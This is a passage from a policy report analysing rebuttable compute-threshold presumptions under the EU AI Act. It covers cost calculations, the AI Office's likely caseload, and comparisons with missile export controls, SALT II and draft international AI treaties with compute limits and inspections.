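Critics can argue that a presumption companies almost never rebut is conclusive in practice. They are right if companies with good cases stay silent or lose, but rebuttals may also be rare because the threshold wrongly covers few models. The relevant figure is the share of wrongly covered models for which companies successfully rebut the presumption. Nobody can calculate it for the AI Act, since no contest is publicly known. Several platform services escaped designation under the Digital Markets Act,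 so its similarly worded presumption was not conclusive.

Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a different reason to expect the compute threshold to dominate. The Act's other tests leave difficult questions open, such as which models count as general-purpose, which of those the AI Office should evaluate and how it should divide its scarce staff among them. The threshold provides "an actual cutoff" (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), so it will probably matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. Heim and Koessler made a similar point a year earlier, describing compute as only one of the Act's routes into the systemic-risk class, but the most concrete.

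Events since then support Caputo. The Commission's guidelines call for notification when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below that threshold. So the threshold also determines which models the Commission learns about. The Commission may never consider whether to designate a model below it, whereas a provider above it can contest the classification, though it may lose.

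Caputo adds that while only a few known companies led the field, regulators could manage with a rough sense of which models mattered. That will no longer be enough if reasoning methods let many more companies reach the frontier without enormous training runs. Officials would then have to rely more on the threshold just as it became a worse guide to capability.

### Rules that yield only to strong reasons

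Legal theorists have long debated when lawmakers should use a precise rule and when they should use a general standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas whoever applies a standard to a case gives it content afterwards. For example, "more than 10^25 FLOP" is a rule, while "capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models" is a standard.

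A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance. But a standard is harder to use, because each company has to predict how an official will apply it and each official has to work out the answer again. Writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when many similar cases will arise. The Commission could have judged each model individually when only a handful were near the frontier, but with hundreds it would need a rule for most of them.

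A rebuttable threshold combines a rule that is cheap to apply with a standard that is more expensive to apply. Every provider applies the rule, and the standard is used only for providers who contest the result. The saving disappears if nearly every provider contests it.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule need not be crude, so over-inclusion alone does not justify case-by-case exceptions. The legislature could instead write a more detailed rule, for example by combining the compute threshold with a minimum benchmark score or, as California did, with company revenue. But in AI such a rule would soon be out of date, and the Commission has not yet adopted any official benchmarks. Rebuttal lets providers raise, for individual models, details that lawmakers could not write into the rule in advance.

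The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1988) argued in *Formalism* that rules limit the choices of the people who apply them, and that this is sometimes good. For example, an official who is not allowed to consider a company's special pleading cannot be misled by it.

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes "presumptive positivism", in which a decision-maker follows a rule even when the result looks somewhat wrong, and sets it aside only when the reasons against it are especially strong. This is stricter than choosing the best result in each case, but less rigid than applying rules without exceptions.

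The words "exceptionally" in the AI Act and "manifestly" in the Commission's guidelines have a similar effect, but a strong reason is different from strong evidence. Suppose a company proves beyond doubt that its model is slightly behind the leading models. The reason for exempting it is still weak, because it is nearly as dangerous as they are. Schauer's decision-maker would probably keep to the rule, whereas under the Commission's reading of the AI Act the model could leave the class. If another model is probably harmless in every respect, there is a strong reason to exempt it but weaker evidence, and it would probably stay in the class.

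When a rule yields to strong reasons, an official has to examine those reasons to see how strong they are, and may then simply be judging each case on its merits. Procedure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The company has to raise the reason itself, and the official can stop at the first serious weakness, much as the Commission did with TikTok. If the Commission studied every forecast in depth, it would decide more accurately but would have to do all the work that a standard requires.

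### An illustrative calculation

Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often the regulator makes mistakes and how much loss those mistakes cause. In an illustrative example, 20 of 100 models above the threshold are harmless and the other 80 are dangerous. Needlessly regulating a harmless model causes a loss of 10 arbitrary units, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one from its duties causes a loss of 200.

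With a fixed trigger, all 20 harmless models carry duties they should not have, at a total cost of 200.

With a presumption, suppose the providers of all 20 harmless models contest, along with those of 10 dangerous ones, and each contest costs 1. The 30 contests cost 30. If 70 per cent of the harmless models succeed, six remain under needless duties, which costs 60. The regulator also wrongly releases a share *p* of the 10 dangerous models, where *p* now stands for this error rate and no longer for a probability about capabilities. The total is:

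30 + 60 + (10 × *p* × 200) = 90 + 2,000*p*

This is less than 200 as long as *p* is below 5.5 per cent, or about one wrong release in every 18 contests over dangerous models. If the regulator releases even one of the 10 dangerous models in this example, the total is 290 and the fixed trigger would have been better.

The break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
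|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A wrong release costs 2,000 instead of 200 | 0.55% |
| A wrong release costs 20 | 55% |
| Only 30% of the harmless models succeed | 1.5% |
| 60 of the 100 models are harmless | 17.5% |
| All 80 dangerous models contest | 0.25% |
| Each contest costs 5 | None, because the presumption costs more even without errors |

A wrong release causes only the harm that the duties would have prevented. Where the duties are light, as in California, that harm may be small, but needless regulation also imposes little burden, so a rebuttal procedure offers less benefit.

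The case for a presumption also gets stronger as a fixed threshold ages, because more of the models above it are ordinary ones. If 60 harmless models were above the threshold instead of 20, the regulator could make three times as many errors and the presumption would still work better than the fixed threshold.

A stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful releases, but it also keeps more harmless models in the class. Suppose a lenient standard frees 90 per cent of the harmless models and 15 per cent of the dangerous ones that contest, a moderate standard frees 70 and 5 per cent, and a strict one frees 40 and 1 per cent. The total costs are 350, 190 and 170. The strict standard has the lowest total, but it leaves 12 of the 20 harmless models under needless duties. When wrong releases are this costly, reducing the cost of errors favours a strict standard, while fairness to models near the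 line favours a lenient one.

The example classifies models as harmless or dangerous, but the AI Act mostly classifies them by how they compare with the leading models. A model well behind the leaders can leave the class even if it could help someone with a cyberattack. The Commission would have applied the law correctly, but releasing the model from the class would still count towards *p*. This makes it harder to keep *p* under 5.5 per cent, unless the Commission uses its power to designate such models on other grounds.

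Designation changes the calculation much more than rebuttal does. Suppose there are also 10 dangerous models below the line, each of which costs 200 while it remains unregulated. The Commission investigates 12 models at a cost of 5 each. It correctly designates four dangerous ones and mistakenly designates two harmless ones. It avoids 800 in losses and adds 80 in costs, a net saving of 720. If the error rate in contests above the line is 2 per cent, the four designs from the beginning of the report compare as follows:

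| Design | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed trigger alone | 2,200 |
| Rebuttable presumption alone | 2,130 |
| Fixed trigger with designation | 1,480 |
| Rebuttable presumption with designation | 1,410 |

The combined design costs the least, but nearly all the saving comes from designation. If the 12 investigations had led to only one correct designation, they would still have saved 120, more than rebuttal could save even with no wrong releases.

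The result assumes that some models below the threshold are dangerous and that a regulator can find them. It also assumes that different people handle contests and investigations. In a small office the same experts do both, and if 30 contests kept them from making one correct designation, the loss of 200 would exceed the contests' total savings.

### Delay, pressure and unequal resources

The AI Act gives companies little reason to contest a presumption just to gain time. Their duties continue while they wait, so delay mainly hurts a provider with a good case. A fixed trigger would not stop companies from going to court either, as the cases brought by Zalando and Amazon showed.

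A deadline would protect that provider, and the Digital Markets Act shows that 45 working days can be enough. But the law would have to specify what happens if the Commission misses the deadline. Granting the exemption automatically would reward companies for sending a small office more documents than it can review. Automatic rejection would be safer, because the duties would continue and the provider would have a decision it could challenge in court.

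The risk of political pressure is a more serious objection. Officials cannot use a fixed trigger to favour a company, but a rebuttal procedure lets them exempt a single model on technical grounds that few outsiders can check. Hacker and colleagues report earlier warnings that the Act's vague benchmarks for high-impact capabilities could lead to uneven and politically influenced designations. They also cite the legal scholar Palumbo, who questions how much political discretion the law delegates and to whom.

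The Commission faces conflicting pressures over the AI Act. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. It also found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

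A fixed threshold is still subject to political pressure. Governments can lobby to raise it, and officials can be slow to enforce it. But a change to the threshold is public and applies to every company, while an exemption helps one company and may remain confidential. Companies can also use designation against each other, for example by urging the Commission to add a foreign rival's model to the class.

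Published reasons are the best safeguard against arbitrary decisions. A decision could state which tests the Commission relied on, how far the model was behind the leaders and what standard of proof the provider had to meet, without revealing how the provider trained the model. Other companies could then demand equal treatment, and researchers could check whether the Commission was consistent. The Commission must give its reasons to the provider, and Article 52 of the AI Act requires a public list of the models in the class, but the Act does not require the Commission to tell the public why a model left the class.

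An exempt company will not object when the Commission is too generous, so somebody else also needs the means to do so. A rival or a safety group would struggle to bring such a case under the AI Act. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office has opened separate complaint channels for citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. Complaints may alert the office to mistakes, but they do not by themselves give anyone the right to challenge an exemption. The legislature could grant that right to a limited group, such as companies that build on the model, or require a second review whenever the scientific panel asks for one. Letting everyone sue would probably cause delays that outweighed the benefits.

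A rebuttal procedure also favours companies with good lawyers and testing teams. Preparing a case costs about the same for large and small companies, and a company with many models can reuse what it learns. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

For now, this objection has limited force above the threshold, because training a model that large takes a large budget. Epoch AI cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and it estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same price per operation, a model at the threshold would have cost very roughly $10 million. A company that can pay this can also pay for a few weeks of legal and technical work. The objection will gain force as computation gets cheaper. It already has more force for a company that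 modifies someone else's model, because that company may become a provider after using as little as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Official benchmarks and a standard form would help such companies, because they would no longer have to devise and defend their own method. Published decisions would also help. If one provider rebutted the presumption by showing a gap of 11 points on a known set of tests, the next could run the same tests and compare its results.

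Under a fixed trigger, small developers below the line know that they are exempt, but if regulators can also designate models below it, those developers can never be quite sure. Hacker and colleagues count clarity and sparing smaller firms among the legitimate reasons for a bright line. Kaplow's analysis leads to the same concern, because people subject to a standard find it hard to predict how it will apply to them.

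The AI Act limits the harm from this uncertainty, because a developer designated for equivalence takes on duties from then on but does not risk a fine for failing to foresee them. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty further by publishing how it weighs the seven criteria in Annex XIII. It could also let developers ask in advance whether a model is likely to be designated, although each answer would take staff time.

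The last objection is that the regulator knows less than the provider and will often be fooled. Outsiders can't even establish compute reliably. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating a model's training compute from benchmark scores, the average error was a factor of 2.2. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

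The provider knows more about its model than the Commission does, which supports placing the burden of proof on the provider. But the provider can still choose tests on which the model does badly, so that it looks less capable, or leave out a training method that it plans to use later. Providers will also contest the presumption more often when they think the Commission will miss something, so the dangerous models that reach the Commission may be the ones it is least able to recognise.

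The Commission can fine companies for misleading information, reopen decisions and test models itself. Whether it can use these powers in every contest depends on how many there are and who is available to handle them.

### The likely caseload

The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has grown quickly. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU had officially been reported above it, though a few others were estimated to exceed it. A year later, Epoch AI had counted 33 worldwide.

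That count stops in mid-2025, but a forecast for a higher threshold allows a rough update. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, so the number roughly doubles each year. It assumes that compute in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so the count above 10^25 should run about 18 months ahead of the count above 10^26. The figures fit this well, since 33 models were above 10^25 in mid-2025 and about 30 are projected above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

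Carrying the same calculation forward gives about 85 models above 10^25 at the start of 2027 and 170 a year later, so the Commission could expect around 85 new models in 2027. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's scenarios for 10^26 range from 10 to 80 models at the start of 2027. Its forecast covers only notable models and omits versions that other companies produce by further training, some of which need their own notification under the AI Act. But some of the models it counts will never be offered in the EU.

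If 30 per cent of the new models led to a contest, as in the illustrative calculation, the Commission would have about 25 cases in 2027. If each case took three people 45 working days, the total would be 3,375 days of work, or about 15 people employed full-time for a year.

Politis reports that 71 of the AI Office's staff work in the two most relevant units, which handle regulation and compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The contests would take up about a fifth of the two units' staff, or about two fifths of the evaluation unit if the work fell mainly on the technical experts. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, which would lower the share of their combined staff to about 14 per cent.

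These averages don't reflect a likely rush in the summer of 2027, when providers of models released before August 2025 face their deadline. If 15 of these providers filed arguments at about the same time, the Commission would need 45 people for nine weeks on top of its other cases.

The same staff also have to study the replies to the AI Office's August information requests and deal with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Mätzler remarks that these "simple" requests for information were less simple than their title suggested. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

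The Commission can manage this number of contests if it decides the easy ones quickly. Reviewing a model that is far behind on every standard test does not require three people for nine weeks. But time spent on contests leaves less for finding capable models below the threshold, and those models accounted for most of the losses in the illustrative calculation.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the start of 2027 from about 85 to about 30 and eliminate most of the contests. But providers of the 55 or so models in between would no longer have to notify the Commission, and any of those models that matched the most capable ones would be as hard to find as those below 10^25 are now. The legislature could avoid this by requiring notification at 10^25 and presuming high-impact capabilities only at 10^26. Providers in the gap would report their compute and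 test results but have no presumption to rebut, and the Commission could designate the few models that stood out. This would require amending the Act, because Article 52(1) currently ties the duty to notify to the same condition that puts a model in the class.

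## Presumptions in agreements between states

A company that contests the AI Act's presumption argues before a regulator that can fine it, and it can challenge the regulator's decision in court. A state accused of training a model above an agreed limit may face no such authority, because an international court can normally hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The states accusing it may rely on intelligence they do not want to reveal, and it may regard its models as military secrets.

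Delay is also more dangerous in agreements between states. AI companies must meet their duties while the Commission considers their arguments, but a state could finish training a prohibited model during the dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and gives an accused state five days to explain itself. At half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that limit in a little over two days, and 100,000 would reach it in under six hours.

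*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals like this as still conceptual or in early negotiations. But arms control has used presumptions for decades, and they work very differently in two of its texts.

### A presumption that exporters can set aside

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal association of governments that try to stop the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on these threats, members apply a presumption against exporting any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Such systems belong to Category I, the most sensitive class.

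The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* call this a "strong presumption to deny", which applies whatever the buyer wants the missile for. A government may depart from it only on "rare occasions" and on two conditions. The buyer's government must make a binding promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to copy it or pass it on without consent. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring the buyer keeps to that purpose.

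The guidelines leave the exporting government to decide, in its "sole and sovereign judgement", whether it has met these conditions. The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), confirms that members take no licensing decisions as a group. The presumption therefore restrains a government only as far as it wants to be restrained, as if a company under the AI Act could rule on its own rebuttal.

The guidelines are stricter about factories. Until further notice, governments will not authorise any export of production facilities for Category I items. A buyer with its own factory could make missiles without seeking further approval, which may be why the members did not want to rely on a presumption here. The strong presumption also applies to any missile, even one below the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre line, if a government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.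 This works much like designation under the AI Act, except that each exporting government makes its own designations.

Large drones show how the presumption has weakened. Some can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so they fall into Category I along with ballistic missiles. In July 2020 the United States began to treat selected Category I drones as Category II, the less sensitive class, if their top speed was below 800 kilometres per hour. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that it did so partly to increase sales. The guidelines contain no such speed test, and changing them requires consensus. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, recounts the US effort to reform the shared rules and presents the new policy as a responsible national way of applying the presumption. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die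 Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) shows that the interest in sales has continued.

An AI agreement built this way would let each government approve training runs above the limit when it saw good reason to. Governments competing over AI would have at least as strong a motive to find such reasons as governments competing to sell drones.

### A conclusive rule with a visible exception

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither side ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986.

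The treaty also set tighter limits on missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Each side could have at most 820 launchers for intercontinental missiles of this kind. Satellite images could show how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

The parties solved this by counting types (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). Once a side had tested a missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the side had also tested that type with one. If a side had developed and tested a launcher for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too, except those used only for tests and training. For example, the Soviet Union had tested its RS-18 with six warheads, so if it had put a single warhead on each of 100 RS-18s, all 100 launchers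 would still have counted towards the limit of 820. The treaty even counted every intercontinental missile launcher in two named areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

This was a conclusive trigger. It counted some launchers that held only one warhead, but it meant that neither side had to rely on what the other said about its missiles.

The treaty counted every American B-52 and B-1 and every Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev bomber as a heavy bomber, unless the aircraft had "functionally related observable differences" which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The absence of a bomb bay might have qualified, but a new coat of paint would not have, because the difference had to bear on what the aircraft could do. The other side also had to be able to check the difference by "national technical means", such as satellites, without entering the country.

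The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes. The treaty required it to give them such differences within six months of entry into force. The two governments named the Tupolev-142, which hunted submarines, as a separate type in the text and added that this set no precedent.

A state could therefore rebut the count, but only by altering the aircraft. It did not have to disclose secret documents, and its rival could gather the evidence independently. The treaty also banned deliberate concealment that hindered such checks. The two sides could take remaining doubts to the Standing Consultative Commission and volunteer information there, but the commission had no neutral judge who could rule against either of them.

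This exception would be hard to copy for AI, because satellite images cannot show what a model can do. The closest equivalent may be a data centre whose chips are connected too slowly to train a large model together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists limits on these connections among the controls in several proposed agreements. The difference would be functional, as SALT II required, but inspectors would have to enter the data centre to check it.

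The counting rule is easier to copy, and Scher and colleagues' draft includes a similar one. It would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, whatever its owner uses it for. The paper calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is of little use for prohibited training.

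### Compute limits in proposed AI treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training compute: Scher and colleagues' draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. An earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also sets a limit.

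| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training supervised or licensed above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest compute limit among the bans is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 10^25 FLOP, would be at about ten times the lowest limit and a hundredth of the highest.

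None of these proposals appears to use a rebuttable presumption. A state that crossed the upper limit could not avoid a violation by showing that its model was weak or harmless. The proposals instead allow flexibility mainly by letting somebody change the limit or grant exceptions in advance.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold under Miotti and Wasil's treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a faster process, in which the head of their treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, keeps both the limits and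 the unanimity rule in its *Summary* (2026).

The technical body could also authorise training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the council vetoed it. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For safe purposes, the technical body could replace this requirement with a "presumption of approval", which would favour the developer.

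Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold leads to audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer could argue that its model was safe, but every model above the threshold would go through the same audit, so crossing the threshold would not create a presumption of wrongdoing that anyone had to rebut.

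Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states keep an agreed limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. The limit could then be raised for every state if evidence showed it was too strict, but that evidence would not excuse a state that had already crossed it.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains one presumption against the accused. Under Article II, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed" to be aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The presumption is conclusive, since the draft has no clause that lets the accused rebut it. If a company trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission, the training would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

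Article XII allows a state, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb another state's AI facilities if it has credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. The attacker would need credible evidence of the training run, but could rely on the assumption in Article II to establish its purpose. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, so the owner of the weather model could contest it on those grounds.

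It is less clear who would hear that argument. The Executive Council can find that a state broke the treaty, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Either could also act alone under Article XII and then block the council from criticizing it. The draft therefore gives its two most powerful members nearly as much discretion as the missile regime, which leaves decisions to each state's "sole and sovereign judgement".

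### What a state should be able to contest

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over what vaguer language means, citing the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Finke's analysis suggests another reason to use them. He argues that if states cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, they will comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. The threat to reputation works only if other governments and the public can recognise a violation, and they can understand a claim that a state used three times the permitted compute much more easily than a dispute over benchmark scores.

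A rebuttal based on capability would also be hard to check. The accused state would have to give its rivals access to the model or ask them to trust its own tests, and it could train the model to do badly on those tests.

To tell whether somebody has crossed a numerical limit on compute, an outsider usually has to infer the amount from chips, buildings and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, as do some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size.

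Suppose intelligence agencies screen 1,000 sites for prohibited AI training, which is secretly taking place at two of them. Their method finds both but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, so 20 of the 22 suspects are innocent. These error rates are invented, but when violations are rare, even a good method produces mostly false alarms. If each false alarm could lead to sanctions or an airstrike, the accused would need a way to rebut the accusation.

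A state could contest either the claim that it crossed the threshold or the assumption that crossing it was dangerous. It should always be able to contest the claim, because the accuser may have mistaken a cryptocurrency mine for a training site. The case for letting it contest the assumption is weaker, because a state with a harmless project can ask for an exemption before training starts, when nobody has to decide under pressure. This takes longer, but it lets the other members check the project first.

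Contestable limits might still make it easier to reach an agreement. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate a treaty that leaves it too little sovereignty. A government with large medical or weather projects may also refuse to sign if one mistake could put it in violation. Advance exemptions would address much of this concern. A right to contest the facts would help with the rest, especially where a company had exceeded the limit without its government's knowledge.

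Finke ranks accuracy above ease of verification when choosing conditions for raising a limit. For accusations, ease of verification should come first, because states may have only hours to stop a training run, whereas they can spend months deciding whether to raise a limit.

### Stopping first and arguing later

A treaty could separate the decision to pause a training run from the decision that a state broke the rules. Credible evidence that a run had crossed the threshold would trigger a pause and an inspection at once. The accused state could not contest either, but it could rebut the finding of a breach before any sanctions followed.

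None of the proposals sets out this combination in full, so it is an inference from their parts. Scher and colleagues come closest. Under their draft, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft also provides for inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, but a rival's accusation alone is not enough to stop a run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and how signatories should settle disputes.

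Suppose a whistleblower reports an undeclared site with 10,000 H100s. In the 24 hours before inspectors arrive, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of Scher and colleagues' limit. A site with 100,000 chips could reach about four times the limit in that time, so the pause would have to begin before the inspection.

The state could then show that the chips had been doing something else, that the run was below the limit, or that the technical body had authorised it. Inspectors could check some of this by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. If they confirmed the state's account, the site would reopen and no violation would be recorded. Otherwise, the state would be in breach.

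The treaty would also need a rule for deadlock. If it required consensus both to resume the run and to find a breach, a disagreement would leave the site closed and the state unpunished. That is reasonable when nobody can establish the facts, because it removes the danger without condemning anyone.

The decision to inspect should not require consensus. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

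A rival could abuse the procedure by reporting innocent sites. The direct cost of a pause would be fairly small. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million. If they last five years, leaving them idle for ten days would waste about $1.7 million of that. Many governments would worry more about what foreign inspectors might see. The draft limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, lets the inspected state approve the inspectors, and allows inspectors to share only information relevant to the treaty. Twenty inspections would not be enough to cover all 22 suspects in the screening example if they were in one country.

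A guilty state might refuse to let inspectors in, but everyone could easily see the refusal. The treaty could treat it as a breach in itself, much as SALT II banned concealment regardless of what a state was hiding. Neither inspections nor such a rule would help with a site that nobody suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could hide a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

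A state that expected to lose could also withdraw. SALT II required six months' notice. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. A pause would have to stay in force throughout the notice period, or a state could escape it by announcing its withdrawal.
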